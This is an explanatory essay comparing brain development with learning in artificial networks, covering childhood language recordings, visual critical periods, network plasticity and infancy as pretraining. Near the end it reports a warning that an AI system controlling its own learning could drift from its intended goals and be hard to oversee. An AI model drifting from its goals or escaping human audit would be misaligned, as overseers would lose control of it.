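Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where seizures begin, and these electrodes record activity far more directly than fMRI. In *Emergence of Language in the Developing Brain*, Evanson, Bulteau and colleagues (2025) used recordings from more than 7,400 electrodes in 46 such patients, aged two to 46, who listened to an average of 40 minutes of *The Little Prince* in French.

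The researchers could detect speech sounds in brain activity about equally well in all age groups. Information about words, such as whether one was a noun or a verb, was weaker in children aged two to five than in older patients. In these children, it was clear in the superior temporal gyrus, a region that processes speech, but not in several other language areas.

They then compared the recordings with two AI models, each before and after training. One was wav2vec 2.0, which learns from recorded speech, and the other was Llama 3.1, a language model trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Training made both models better at predicting brain activity. Llama's predictions improved more for the two older groups than for the youngest. Evanson and colleagues conclude that language representations develop in similar ways in children and in models.

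The evidence for a shared path of development is limited, because the study tested each model only before and after training. A partly trained Llama might match a four-year-old better than either version does, or it might not match anyone well. The age differences were also barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.041 and 0.021), and the match with wav2vec did not clearly change with age. Noisier recordings are unlikely to explain the weaker match in young children, since speech sounds were about equally detectable at every age. But a three-year-old may not follow *The Little Prince*, in which case the weaker match reflects poor comprehension of this story as much as an immature language system.

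Separate recordings from 42 children with epilepsy support the broad order. Kries (2025) also found that more symbolic features of speech become detectable later than acoustic ones. The relationship with language models is less clear. In *Contextual language representations link narrative processing to language and literacy in children*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) scanned 23 Cantonese-speaking children as they listened to a story, and compared the scans with a small language model, Gemma 3 1B. Children with higher literacy scores matched the model less well in some regions, which is the opposite of what we would expect if children's brains became more like language models as their language improved. Only 16 children had complete scores, and seven of those had a learning disorder, so this is weak evidence against a shared path. It does show that a closer match can't simply be taken as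 a sign of more advanced language.

### What a match says about learning

Studies like those of Evanson and He look for a linear match. They try to predict the activity at one place in the brain from a weighted sum of the activity in the network:

predicted activity = *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is the activity of one network unit, or a summary of several, in response to a word. The researchers choose the weights *β* using part of the data and test the prediction on the rest. If the prediction succeeds, the network captures something about the input that the brain also responds to, and a simple calculation can extract it.

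The match may still be small. In the study by He and colleagues, the language model explained less than 2% of the variation in brain activity beyond what sound and other factors explained, even in the best-predicted quarter of each region. Much of the remaining variation is probably noise. Learning also doesn't account for all of the match, since even untrained models partly predicted the brain's responses to speech in Evanson and colleagues' study.

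Two networks can also have matching tables of similarities when their individual units respond to different things. Suppose one network represents a canary as (1, 0) and a salmon as (0, 1), and another rotates these by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The distance between canary and salmon is the same in both networks, so their tables match perfectly. But the first network has a unit that responds only to canaries, while both units in the second respond to both animals. Saxe and colleagues showed that learning in their linear network leaves this rotation undetermined, so even two copies of the network can differ in this way.

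Training can make a network more like a brain in ways that depend on the audio it was trained on. *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain* (2022) reports that a speech model can learn features specific to the language of the people whose brains were scanned. This is good evidence that experience shapes the representation, but much weaker evidence that brain and network change their connections by the same rule, because different rules can extract the same regularities from the same input.

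Words for related things, such as "tree" and "plant", tend to occur near each other in text. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) proved that, under simple assumptions, this is enough to arrange words in a hierarchy, with broad divisions such as animal and plant accounting for more of the arrangement than fine ones. They calculated one set of word representations directly from a table of how often words occur together, without any step-by-step training. The language model Gemma 2B had a similar arrangement. Finding it in a child's brain too would show that the brain was sensitive to these regularities, but not how it had learned them.

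The linear networks show why researchers need to observe learning as it happens. A single-layer network can end up giving exactly the same answers as a two-layer one. Their answers differ only during learning, when the two-layer network jumps from one stage to the next and temporarily predicts that salmon can fly. To look for a similar difference in children, researchers would have to record the same child repeatedly and compare the recordings with partly trained networks. This is not yet practical with infant fMRI. When O'Doherty and colleagues compared scans of the same babies at two and nine months, they found no sign that a baby's later scan resembled its own earlier one more than it resembled another baby's.

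## Why early experience can have lasting effects

A linear network with enough training learns every distinction in its data, even the weak ones. Animals can't always make up for missed early experience later. A kitten that can't see shapes through one eye for its first three months is blind in that eye afterwards, although the eye itself still works. Bad early data can also do lasting harm to artificial networks, but the cause may be different.

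### Closing one eye

In the early 1960s, Hubel and Wiesel stitched one eye shut in young kittens. When they opened the eye after three months, most cells in the visual cortex responded only to the other eye. The closed lid had let in light but no shapes. Wiesel (1981), in *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment*, explains that this was enough to cause the change because these cells respond to contours and ignore changes in diffuse light. Adult cats showed no such change.

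Later work on monkeys located the damage. The relay cells in the thalamus still responded briskly to the deprived eye, so the fault lay in their connections to the cortex. There, inputs from the two eyes normally form alternating bands about half a millimetre wide. After early closure, the open eye's bands had expanded and the closed eye's had shrunk. The effect depended on the monkey's age:

| Age when one eye closed | Length of closure | Effect on cortical cells |
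|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 18 months | Nearly all respond only to the open eye |
| 10 weeks | 4 months | Strong shift to the open eye |
| 1 year | 1 year | Moderate shift |
| 6 years | 18 months | No obvious change |

Closing one of a monkey's eyes for a few days in its first six weeks was enough to have lasting effects. One monkey had an eye closed from day 21 to day 30 and then lived for four years with both eyes open. It slowly regained some sight in the deprived eye, but most of the cells recorded still didn't respond to it.

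Kittens suddenly become susceptible to visual deprivation at the start of their fourth week, according to *Treatment of amblyopia in the adult*. Their susceptibility is greatest between the sixth and eighth weeks and is gone after the third month. Wiesel estimates that people are most susceptible in their first year and may remain somewhat susceptible until age five to ten. Adults see normally after surgery to remove cataracts they have had for many years.

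Lack of use doesn't fully explain the damage. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* compares kittens that had one eye closed with kittens that had both closed. With one eye closed, more than 98% of the recorded cells stopped responding to that eye. With both closed, more than half still responded to both eyes. Hubel and Wiesel inferred that the two eyes compete for connections, so an eye loses the most connections when the other is working.

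They also opened the closed eye and closed the good one. In monkeys three or six weeks old, nearly all the cells switched to the eye that had been closed first. At one year, the swap had no effect, even two and a half years later.

### What opens and closes the window

Much of what neuroscientists know about the timing comes from experiments in which Takao Hensch and others altered the chemistry of the mouse visual cortex. In the standard account, the window opens when parvalbumin cells mature. These fast-firing inhibitory neurons quiet their neighbours by releasing the transmitter GABA. Mice that lack an enzyme for making GABA don't respond to eye closure in the usual way. *Regulation of the E/I-balance by the neural matrisome* describes how benzodiazepines, drugs that strengthen the effect of GABA, restored their plasticity. In normal mice, the same drugs can open the window earlier, according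 to *Glial regulation of critical period plasticity*.

Other molecules act as brakes on plasticity and end the critical period. One brake is the perineuronal net, a mesh of proteins and sugars that forms around parvalbumin cells as they mature. Others include a receptor for signals from myelin and a protein called Lynx1, which alters the balance between excitation and inhibition. *Regulating Critical Period Plasticity* reports that removing these brakes makes the adult cortex respond to eye closure again. An enzyme that breaks down the nets can have this effect.

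Transplanting immature neurons can also reopen the critical period. When researchers put immature parvalbumin cells into the visual cortex of adult mice, plasticity returned about 34 days later. By then the new cells had reached the age at which a mouse's own cells are thought to start the normal critical period.

There is much less evidence in people. BOLD's *Turning back the learning clock* describes a 2013 study in which Hensch and colleagues gave adults valproic acid, a mood stabiliser, to see whether they could learn perfect pitch. After two weeks, the adults were better at naming pitches but still far from having perfect pitch.

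Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025), in *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, agree that the critical period ends but argue that it has no distinct start. Spontaneous activity already shapes the cortex before a mouse's eyes open, so it would be odd if vision had no influence in the week after they open. They think the traditional measure, the relative strength of responses to the two eyes, hid this influence. Each side of the cortex develops responses to the eye on the opposite side of the head first. Closing that eye early stops responses to the other eye from developing properly, so the ratio looks normal for the animal's age even though the closure has changed the circuit.

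They argue that inhibition consolidates what the cortex has learned, and that a brief loss of inhibition after eye closure lets the cortex change. They explain the transplants in the same way, since the new cells may easily lose their inputs when vision is poor. Their criticism of the measure is convincing. The mice that lack GABA are harder to explain this way, because weak inhibition should make them more plastic. Perhaps plasticity depends on a drop in inhibition, and these mice have too little inhibition for it to drop much. Either way, changing the brain's chemistry changes how much the same experience can alter the cortex.

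### Blurred images early in training

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017, published at a conference in 2019), Achille, Rovere and Soatto tested whether an artificial network could have a critical period even though it has no parvalbumin cells or perineuronal nets. They trained a convolutional network to sort small photographs into ten categories. To imitate a cataract, they blurred each image by shrinking it from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging it again. After a varying number of epochs, or passes through the data, they removed the blur and trained the network on clean images for another 160 epochs.

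If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered. In the worst cases it made about three times as many errors as a network trained only on clean images. When the researchers moved a 40-epoch period of blur to different points in training, it did the most harm around epoch 30, when the network was normally improving fast, and little or none late in training.

The harm also depended on the kind of deficit. Turning the images upside down or scrambling the category labels did no lasting harm. Replacing the images with random noise did some, though less than blurring them. A network trained on blurred photographs learns to manage without fine detail, whereas one trained on noise learns nothing about photographs. Similarly, animals reared in darkness tend to suffer less than animals reared in the light but deprived of normal vision, and their critical period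 can last longer.

Achille and colleagues found a critical period even when they held the learning rate constant, although it then lasted longer. In their main experiment the learning rate fell by 3% each epoch, so a network that first received clean images at epoch 100 learned from them at about 5% of the original rate. That schedule is close to a built-in biological timetable and could have produced the effect by itself. The critical period also appeared in other kinds of network, and the effect was stronger in deeper networks.

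To find out what changed inside the network, they measured its Fisher information, which says how much its predictions change when someone nudges its weights. For one weight *w* it is

*F* = average of (∂ ln *p*(*y*|*x*) / ∂*w*)²

where *p*(*y*|*x*) is the probability the network gives to answer *y* for input *x*. The average runs over the inputs and over answers drawn from the network's own predictions. Take a network with one weight that chooses between two answers and gives the first a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). Then *F* = *p*(1 − *p*). At *w* = 0 the network is undecided and *F* is 0.25. At *w* = 4 it is 98% sure and *F* is about 0.02, so a small nudge hardly matters.

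Achille and colleagues added up this quantity over all the weights. The total rose steeply early in training and then fell, while accuracy kept improving slowly. Sensitivity to blur rose and fell with the total. In normal training the middle layers came to matter most, but after a long period of blurred images the top layers did. The middle layers partly recovered if clean images were introduced early enough, but the arrangement hardly changed if they were introduced late.

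The fall in Fisher information has been compared with the pruning of synapses, but that comparison needs care. In the one-weight example, *F* falls simply as the network becomes confident, with no loss of connections. Fisher information closely matches sensitivity, but this correlation doesn't show that a high value causes the damage.

### Two pathways that share a task

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found a case simple enough to work out by hand. They gave a linear network two pathways, like two eyes, whose outputs add up. For a single distinction of strength *S*, let *K*₁ and *K*₂ be the parts that each pathway has learned. With two layers and equal weights in both, the equation for one learned distinction becomes

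*τ* d*K*₁/d*t* = 2*K*₁(*S* − *K*₁ − *K*₂)

*τ* d*K*₂/d*t* = 2*K*₂(*S* − *K*₁ − *K*₂)

The term in brackets is the remaining error, which is the same for both pathways. Both shares therefore grow by the same percentage at any moment, so their ratio stays fixed. If *S* = 1 and both start at 0.01, each ends at 0.5.

Now block learning in the second pathway until the first reaches 0.5. The ratio is then 50 to 1. After the block ends, the ratio stays there while the two pathways learn the rest, so they finish at about 0.98 and 0.02. The timing of the block makes a large difference:

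| Block on the second pathway | Final *K*₁ | Final *K*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| From the start until *K*₁ = 0.02, which takes 0.36*τ* | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Also 0.36*τ*, but starting when both shares are 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| From the start until *K*₁ = 0.5, which takes 2.3*τ* | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Any length, after learning is complete | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A late block changes nothing because no error remains to drive learning. The network has not aged, and its learning rate is the same throughout.

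Adding layers makes the competition stronger. With *D* layers, each share grows in proportion to *K* raised to the power 2 − 2/*D*. In a single layer this power is zero, so both pathways gain equally after the long block, and the second still ends with about a quarter of the task. With three layers, the second pathway ends with only 0.012, barely more than it started with.

The model also reproduces some more detailed results from animals. Blocking both pathways pauses learning without changing the ratio, which fits the finding that closing both of a kitten's eyes has a milder effect than closing one. In a 1972 experiment, Rainer Guillery closed one eye of an animal and damaged a small patch of the retina in the other. The closed eye kept its influence over the part of the cortex that served the damaged patch. Similarly, when Kleinman and colleagues removed one feature from the open pathway,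 the blocked pathway later learned exactly that feature.

Real eyes are less symmetrical than the pathways in these equations. Gorzek and Trachtenberg describe mouse experiments in which responses to the eye on the opposite side of the head weakened by the same amount whether one eye was shut or both. Only responses to the eye on the same side depended on competition. The equations therefore describe at most part of what happens in a mouse.

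The two-pathway network also learns the whole task in every case, so it can't explain why early blur makes a network less accurate. To study that loss of accuracy, Kleinman and colleagues trained linear networks to fill in the missing entries of a 100 × 100 table, first with a table built from ten underlying patterns and then with one built from five. When the networks were given 2,000 of the 10,000 entries, long training on the first table made deeper networks worse at predicting the rest. When they were given 3,000 or more, the harm disappeared. Early training did lasting damage only when the later data fit more than one completed table.

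Nonlinear networks recover less easily. In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022), the same three researchers sent each half of an image through its own pathway and blurred one half early in training. After enough blur, the final units responded only to the half that had stayed sharp, and 180 epochs of normal images didn't restore full accuracy. Networks that also had to reconstruct one input from the other were much more resilient. This suggests that models combining inputs such as sound and video could be made more resilient by training them from the start to predict each input from the other.

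### Why early blur helps in other experiments

Differences in the schedule and the measure of success explain most of the apparent conflict between these results and the experiments in which blurred or faint early images improved a network.

Achille and colleagues kept the blur at full strength, which left only 64 distinct pixels in each image, and then removed it all at once. Lasting damage occurred when the blur continued until the network had largely settled. Jinsi and colleagues sharpened their images gradually, so fine detail returned while the network was still changing. In Lu's experiment, most of the blur was gone after about six passes, which represented the first year of life.

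Passes aren't a reliable measure of training time, though. Lu's larger training set was 30 times the size of the one Achille used, so six of Lu's passes contain more images than 60 of Achille's. A better comparison would time the blur relative to each network's learning curve.

Achille and colleagues also measured accuracy on tiny photographs, where the blur had removed detail the network later needed. Lu's networks mainly gained a stronger preference for shape, sometimes with lower accuracy. Early blur can therefore make a network rely more on shape but use fine detail less well. Whether that is a benefit depends on the task. To separate the effects, researchers would need to train one kind of network with both gradual and sudden schedules, and measure both accuracy and shape preference.

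### Tests with a first and second language

People who start learning a second language in childhood usually become better at it than those who start as adults. Adults who move abroad seldom forget their first language, but young children can. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, looked for both patterns in two kinds of transformer, with 125 and 137 million weights. They trained some models on German or Finnish and then on English, and others on both languages from the start. Each model made six passes through 600 million tokens of each language.

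Neither pattern appeared. Models that began English late did as well as those that learned both languages together, or slightly better. Models that stopped training on their first language quickly lost nearly all of it, even when they had first trained on it for much longer (48 passes).

The comparison involves more than age, because a model that has forgotten German can use all its weights for English, while one that learns both together has to keep both. When training on the first language continued alongside the second, English got worse in one kind of model and better in the other. But the models clearly forget their first language quickly when training on it stops, unlike adult emigrants, who tend to keep theirs.

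The researchers could produce both human patterns by reducing plasticity after the first language. They added a penalty to the loss:

loss = loss on the second language + *λ* Σ *F*ᵢ(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ᵢ*)²

Here *θ*ᵢ is a weight, *θ*ᵢ* is its value at the end of first-language training, and *F*ᵢ is its Fisher information. The penalty makes weights that mattered for the first language harder to change, and *λ* sets its strength. With a strong penalty, the model kept its first language but learned little of the second, and with a weak one it did the opposite. A single loss of plasticity can therefore produce both human patterns, though the experiment doesn't show that it does so in people.

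In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) looked for these effects in models trained on recordings of parents talking to young children. They tested how well the models could tell apart English syllables that differ in one sound. Models that started English later did no worse, and usually did better. Models that had spent longer on English as a first language lost more of it when they switched to a second language. However, every model received the same amount of second-language training, so those that started later had more training in total, which could explain the improvement.

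Some people adopted from Korea as children can't recognise Korean as adults, yet relearn its sounds faster than others do. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in speech-recognition models. They trained the models on one language, such as German, then switched them abruptly to another, such as French. They kept the learning rate from falling late in training so that a falling rate couldn't preserve what the models had learned early on.

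After the models switched from German to French, their accuracy on German soon fell to about what they could achieve by ignoring the audio, while their accuracy on French ended up level with that of models that had learned only French. But when they trained on German again, they reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer training steps than models that had never been exposed to it. They also needed 12.8% fewer steps than models that had started with English, so the benefit didn't come merely from having learned some other language first.

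The traces were mostly in the lowest four of the 12 layers that process the sound. When the researchers replaced these layers with those of a model that had never learned German, the advantage shrank more than when they replaced higher ones. Plantinga and colleagues suggest that low layers change less because all the layers above depend on them. This would also fit Achille's results, where blurred images did lasting harm but upside-down images did not.

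They describe their result as a critical-period effect, but this claim goes further than the evidence. The models learned their second language fully, so no critical period had ended. The researchers also did not give other models the same amount of German later in training. That comparison would show whether early exposure leaves a stronger trace than late exposure. They did show that a lasting trace of a forgotten language can arise without any biological change in plasticity.

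*Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training* (Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi, 2026) provides little evidence about the effects of timing. The study trained a two-layer model on 2,490 sentences per language, with one run per condition, and did not vary when the second language began. A penalty on changing important weights barely altered the model's representations.

### Networks that become harder to train

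Artificial networks can lose plasticity, but often the loss builds up over long training rather than following an early window. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell apart two new categories of photograph. Accuracy was about 89% on early tasks and fell to about 77% by the 2,000th, roughly what a linear network achieves. As training went on, weights grew large, many units stopped responding to anything, and the remaining units became less varied. Dohare's team prevented the loss of plasticity by continually resetting a small number of the least useful units to fresh random weights.

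This loss of plasticity builds up over thousands of tasks and can occur even if the network's early data were good. It makes the network learn any new task badly, unlike the forgetting in the language experiments, where a network that forgets German can still learn French.

More pretraining can make a language model perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Jacob Springer and colleagues compared versions of a model with a billion weights. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored more than two percentage points lower on several standard tests than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The cause seems to be that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights, so fine-tuning damages abilities it already has. This sensitivity differs from the adult cortex's resistance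 to change.

Gentler fine-tuning can reduce the damage, but the model then learns the new task less well. Engineers can also intervene during pretraining. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that pulling weights more strongly towards zero at that stage lets models gain more from fine-tuning, even when it makes them slightly worse beforehand. Achille and colleagues had earlier found that the same technique lengthened the critical period in their image networks. In both cases, engineers control how plastic the network stays through a setting that isn't tied to the network's age.

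### What needs a biological timetable

Early deprivation can do lasting harm even to a linear network with a constant learning rate, so lasting harm alone doesn't show that a brain has a biological timetable. Plantinga and colleagues propose that researchers first work out how much ordinary learning explains, and use maturation to explain only what remains. When one eye is closed, ordinary learning can explain why the open eye gains an advantage and why earlier closure has a greater effect.

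This explanation can't easily account for the experiments that switched which eye was closed. If we remove the output of the dominant pathway in Kleinman's network, the error returns, and the weak pathway grows from 0.02 until it performs the whole task. This happens no matter how long the network has trained. In monkeys, switching the closed eye worked at three and six weeks but not at one year, so something else had made the cortex resist change. The drug, enzyme and transplant experiments point to the same conclusion, because they alter plasticity while the animal's visual experience stays the same.

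Rearing an animal in darkness can prolong the critical period, so age alone doesn't determine when it ends. The explanation for language is less certain. Standard neural networks forget their first language when they stop receiving it, so adults must have some protection that these networks lack. That protection could be a biological loss of plasticity, but adults may also maintain a language by thinking or talking to themselves in it.

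An experiment on adult animals could distinguish between the two explanations for vision. Researchers would remove the molecular brakes in animals that had one eye closed early in life, then let some see through both eyes and cover the good eye of the others. If the brakes alone had preserved the damage, both groups should recover. In the two-pathway network, the weak pathway recovers only when the strong one is inactive, so if vision works the same way, only the animals with the good eye covered should recover.

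## Whether infancy is a pretraining phase

A foal or a chick can walk on its first day, while most human babies take about a year and need constant care in the meantime. *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* (Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet, 2024) proposes that this long helplessness is useful because it gives babies time to learn the regularities in what they see, hear and feel, which they later use to walk and talk. The paper compares this to the way developers build a foundation model, by pretraining a large network on broad data and later adapting it to many tasks.

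The older explanation is that human babies are born too early. Walking upright limits the width of the pelvis and human heads are big, so birth has to happen while the brain is immature. In another version, birth happens when the mother can't supply enough energy for the fetus to keep growing.

### How mature a newborn's brain is

Both versions assume that a human newborn's brain is unusually immature. Cusack and colleagues checked this using Translating Time, a long-running project that compares the timing of 271 events in 18 mammal species. The events include the production of particular groups of neurons, the first synapses in part of the thalamus and the emergence of simple behaviour, according to *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species*.

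The events happen in much the same order in every species, so a model can give each one a score, from 0 for the earliest to 1 for the latest. Each species then moves through the scores at its own pace:

ln(age) = *a* + *b* × score

Age is in days since conception, and *a* and *b* are constants for the species. The value of *b* is 3.72 for humans and 2.91 for sheep. Humans are born at about 270 days, which corresponds to a score of 0.695, so an event with a score of 0.8 should happen at 270 × e^(3.72 × 0.105), or about 400 days, which is four months after birth.

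Mammals are born at different stages of brain development. Mice are born before many of their axons have grown, while sheep are born at a much later stage. Humans already have most of their neurons and axons at birth, so a human newborn's brain is more mature than those of many other newborn mammals.

Human newborns are slightly less mature than those of other apes. In *The evolution of human altriciality and brain development in comparative context*, Gómez-Robles, Nicolaou and colleagues (2023) used the same timetable to calculate that other great apes are born at scores of 0.728 to 0.756. A human pregnancy would have to last 321 days, about seven weeks longer than it does, to reach that stage. The gap looks bigger when measured by brain size, mostly because adult human brains are so large. A newborn human's brain is less than 25% of its adult size, while a newborn chimpanzee's is 35–40%.

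Gómez-Robles and colleagues also estimated the timetable of brain development for extinct relatives of humans. Of 215 events, only 13 moved from before birth to after it as brains grew larger. Twelve of these are the start of myelination in some part of the brain, and the other is the start of the critical period for input from the two eyes.

The first premise therefore holds up fairly well, but comparing species also weakens the case for a special explanation. Gómez-Robles and colleagues cite evidence that brain size accurately predicts when humans and other mammals begin to walk. If so, human babies walk at about the age expected of a mammal with such a large brain, whether or not the delay helps them learn.

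### The case for learning before acting

The second premise is that the infant cortex already processes sensory input. The main long-distance connections in a newborn's brain resemble an adult's, and many of the same regions are active together. Activity in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, changes as three-month-olds learn sequences of pictures. O'Doherty and colleagues later strengthened this premise by finding that the cortex represents visual categories at two months.

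The third premise comes from machine learning. If engineers train a large network directly on one narrow task, it often learns the quirks of its examples and adapts poorly to anything else. Self-supervised pretraining reduces this problem, and larger networks benefit more. Pretraining can also help with movement. A simulated agent that has learned to walk by reinforcement learning may need complete retraining to do something else, while one that first learned by watching can adapt to several tasks.

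Cusack and colleagues then argue by elimination. Babies understand very few words before about eight months, so they have few labels to learn from. They control few movements, which limits trial and error. But they receive a lot of sensory input, which is enough for self-supervised learning. Cusack and colleagues propose that the brain builds representations in the first months that are "not yet connected to outputs". It links them to words and actions later, much as an engineer adds a classifier or a component that chooses actions to a pretrained network.

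The machine-learning evidence doesn't quite support this last step. It shows that pretraining works better than no pretraining, but not that learning by watching works better than learning by acting for a learner that can do both. Engineers often pretrain on recordings because recordings are easy to obtain and trial and error is slow, whereas a baby gets new sensory input every time it turns its head.

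The theory does make predictions that researchers can test, and three of them already face some evidence:

| Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Activity in an infant's cortex first resembles that of self-supervised networks, and later that of networks trained with labels | In O'Doherty's scans, both kinds of network matched infants about equally well |
| Frontal regions for choosing actions join in after the helpless period | Visual attention already engages the prefrontal cortex early in the first year, though this may not involve choosing actions |
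| Species with a longer helpless period develop visual features suited to their own special skills | Macaques have a shorter helpless period, but their visual representations look much like those of humans |

Cusack and colleagues raise the macaque problem themselves. They also acknowledge that babies may walk late for reasons specific to movement, since balancing on two legs is hard and the human brain grows a great deal in the first two years.

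Cusack's theory also predicts that the kind of learning changes at the end of the helpless period. This separates it from the view of the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who describes childhood as a gradual shift from exploring to exploiting what one knows. She compares this shift to simulated annealing, a search method that starts with large random steps and slowly makes them smaller. Both theories expect a slow start to help later.

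### Babies who already act

Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu (2025), in *‘Helpless’ infants are active, goal-directed agents*, accept that babies learn from statistical patterns and that their brains are fairly mature, but argue that this learning is connected to action from the start. Fetuses learn which sensations follow their own movements. Within weeks of birth, babies learn from rewards and cry in ways that bring a caregiver. Xu and Triesch (2026) recount in *Infants and Mobiles* that infants of two to three months kick more when kicking moves a mobile above them. Between two and five months, babies start making sounds to get adults to respond, and the responses help them develop the sounds of speech.

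Perception and action also develop together. By three months, a baby's own experience of acting changes what it expects other people to do. At three to four months, well before babies can say a word, language starts to influence how they group objects. Labels may therefore matter earlier than Cusack and colleagues assume.

Zettersten and colleagues also point out that babies reach motor milestones at ages that vary by months, partly because of how adults care for them. If a helpless period is valuable pretraining, babies who start moving early should do worse later. They argue that earlier walking instead predicts earlier language.

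Finally, they object to the word "helpless". Newborns turn towards a nipple, seek eye contact and soon smile, which helps them get food and care. Zettersten and colleagues suggest that long dependence gives children time to learn from other people, an idea that *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* develops. Cusack and colleagues think social learning is only part of the explanation, and predict that babies learn about objects at least as quickly as about people.

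### Which findings decide between the views

The evidence that babies act to produce effects counts most against the foundation-model theory, at least in its strict form. If a two-month-old kicks more because kicking moves the mobile, its brain has already connected what it sees with what it does.

A weaker version of the claim that infancy is a pretraining phase could still be true. Blumberg and Adolph (2023), in *Infant action and cognition*, argue that the motor cortex of mammals develops over a long period. Lower parts of the brain might therefore produce many early movements while the cortex is still learning mainly by observation. The cortex would then be in something like a pretraining phase even while the baby was acting, though the baby's actions would still affect the data its cortex received.

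The argument from walking is less convincing. Children who develop quickly in general may walk and talk early without either skill helping the other, and walking also changes what a child sees and whom it meets. *Genome-wide association meta-analysis of age at onset of walking* (Gui, Hollowell and colleagues, 2025) studied the genes of 70,560 infants and found a weak pattern in the opposite direction. Genetic variants linked to later walking tended to be linked to more education (a genetic correlation of 0.119) and better cognitive performance (0.092).

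Walking age doesn't favour either view, though this result seems to support Cusack. The link with education was no longer statistically significant once Gui and colleagues accounted for genetic variants linked to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which tend to go with earlier walking. A few weeks' difference in walking age is also a poor measure of how much "pretraining" a baby has had.

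Chicks are a more serious problem for the theory. Pandey and colleagues compared chicks with self-supervised networks and found that both learned to recognise an object in much the same way, although the chicks could already walk. An animal therefore doesn't have to be helpless to learn in this way. Cusack and colleagues could reply that a larger brain with more to learn benefits more from a helpless period, but that claim still needs evidence.

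A direct test would train two copies of a large network on equal amounts of data. One would choose its own viewpoints and actions from the start, and the other would train on recordings before it began to act. If the second adapted better to new tasks, infant helplessness could have a benefit. If the first did better, the theory would lose much of its support from machine learning.

Researchers also need to scan babies repeatedly across the first two years to see whether their learning changes abruptly or several kinds of learning operate throughout. According to posts by Cusack (2026), the group defended its theory in a reply to Zettersten in May 2025, and a new European grant will fund work that combines scans of awake infants with AI models.

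For now, "pretraining" is a reasonable name for one kind of learning that babies do, since they learn a lot without labels and reuse it later. The evidence that this learning forms a separate phase is poor.

### Observation, action and a controller

Most language models do have separate phases, pretraining and then reinforcement learning. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) treats this separation as a defect to fix. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik agree with Zettersten that children learn both by watching and by acting from birth, and they propose a three-part AI system that would do the same.

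System A learns by observation. It splits each piece of data into an input, *x*(in), and a target, *x*(tar), such as the start of a video and the frame that follows. It then looks for the weights *θ* that make the average error as small as possible:

*θ*\* = arg min over *θ* of E[*L*(*f*(*x*(in)), *x*(tar))]

Here *f* is the network, *L* is the loss and E is the average over the data. No action appears in the formula, so System A cannot choose what to observe next. It also has difficulty distinguishing causes from coincidences.

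System B learns by acting. It looks for a policy *π*, a rule for choosing an action *a* in each situation *s*, that makes the expected total reward as large as possible:

*J*(*π*) = E[Σₜ *γ*ᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)]

The reward at time *t* is *r*, and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With *γ* = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away counts as 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. System B can learn what its actions cause, but it may need a huge number of attempts, and someone has to supply the reward.

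Each system can make up for some of the other's weaknesses. System A can give System B a compact description of the situation and a prediction of what each action would do. In one experiment with Atari games, an agent that learned such descriptions from the screen played as well as one that received hand-coded descriptions. System B can collect useful data for System A, as a baby does when it turns towards a face.

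System M selects which kind of learning to use. It monitors a few summary signals, such as prediction error, uncertainty, low energy or another person's direct gaze, and opens or closes connections between the other parts. For example, it might use System B while an infant experiments with an unfamiliar toy, then switch to System A when a parent begins to demonstrate it. During sleep, it could disconnect the senses and muscles while both systems learn from stored memories.

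System M doesn't learn during the agent's life. An outer loop, which stands in for evolution, sets its rules and the starting state of the other two systems. If *φ* is the agent's "genome", the loop searches for

*φ*\* = arg min over *φ* of *L*(*A*₀…*A*ₖ, *B*₀…*B*ₖ)

where *A*₀ to *A*ₖ and *B*₀ to *B*ₖ are the successive states of the two systems over a lifetime, and *L* is now a score for how badly that life went. The genome produces *A*₀, *B*₀ and *M*, and experience does the rest. This would be extremely expensive, because a whole lifetime gives the outer loop only one data point. Dupoux and colleagues expect to need millions of simulated lives. If each took one machine a day, a million would take about 2,700 machine-years.

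Parts of this design can be used without accepting the whole, and several already exist. MuZero, a 2020 program, learned to predict the consequences of its moves and used these predictions to plan in Go and video games. An outer evolutionary loop produced Fehrman's simulated zebrafish, though they learned nothing during their lives. In *Curiosity-driven development of action and language in robots through self-exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2026) trained simulated robots to carry out commands such as "push red cube". The robots learned faster when curiosity guided their exploration.

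Dupoux and colleagues describe their system as a blueprint and have not built all of it. They think fully autonomous learners of broad scope are "probably decades away", but this is a guess that isn't based on any measured trend. They also warn that a system that controls its own learning would be harder to keep to its intended goals, and suggest that people should be able to audit and restrict System M.

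### Whether AI systems learn after deployment

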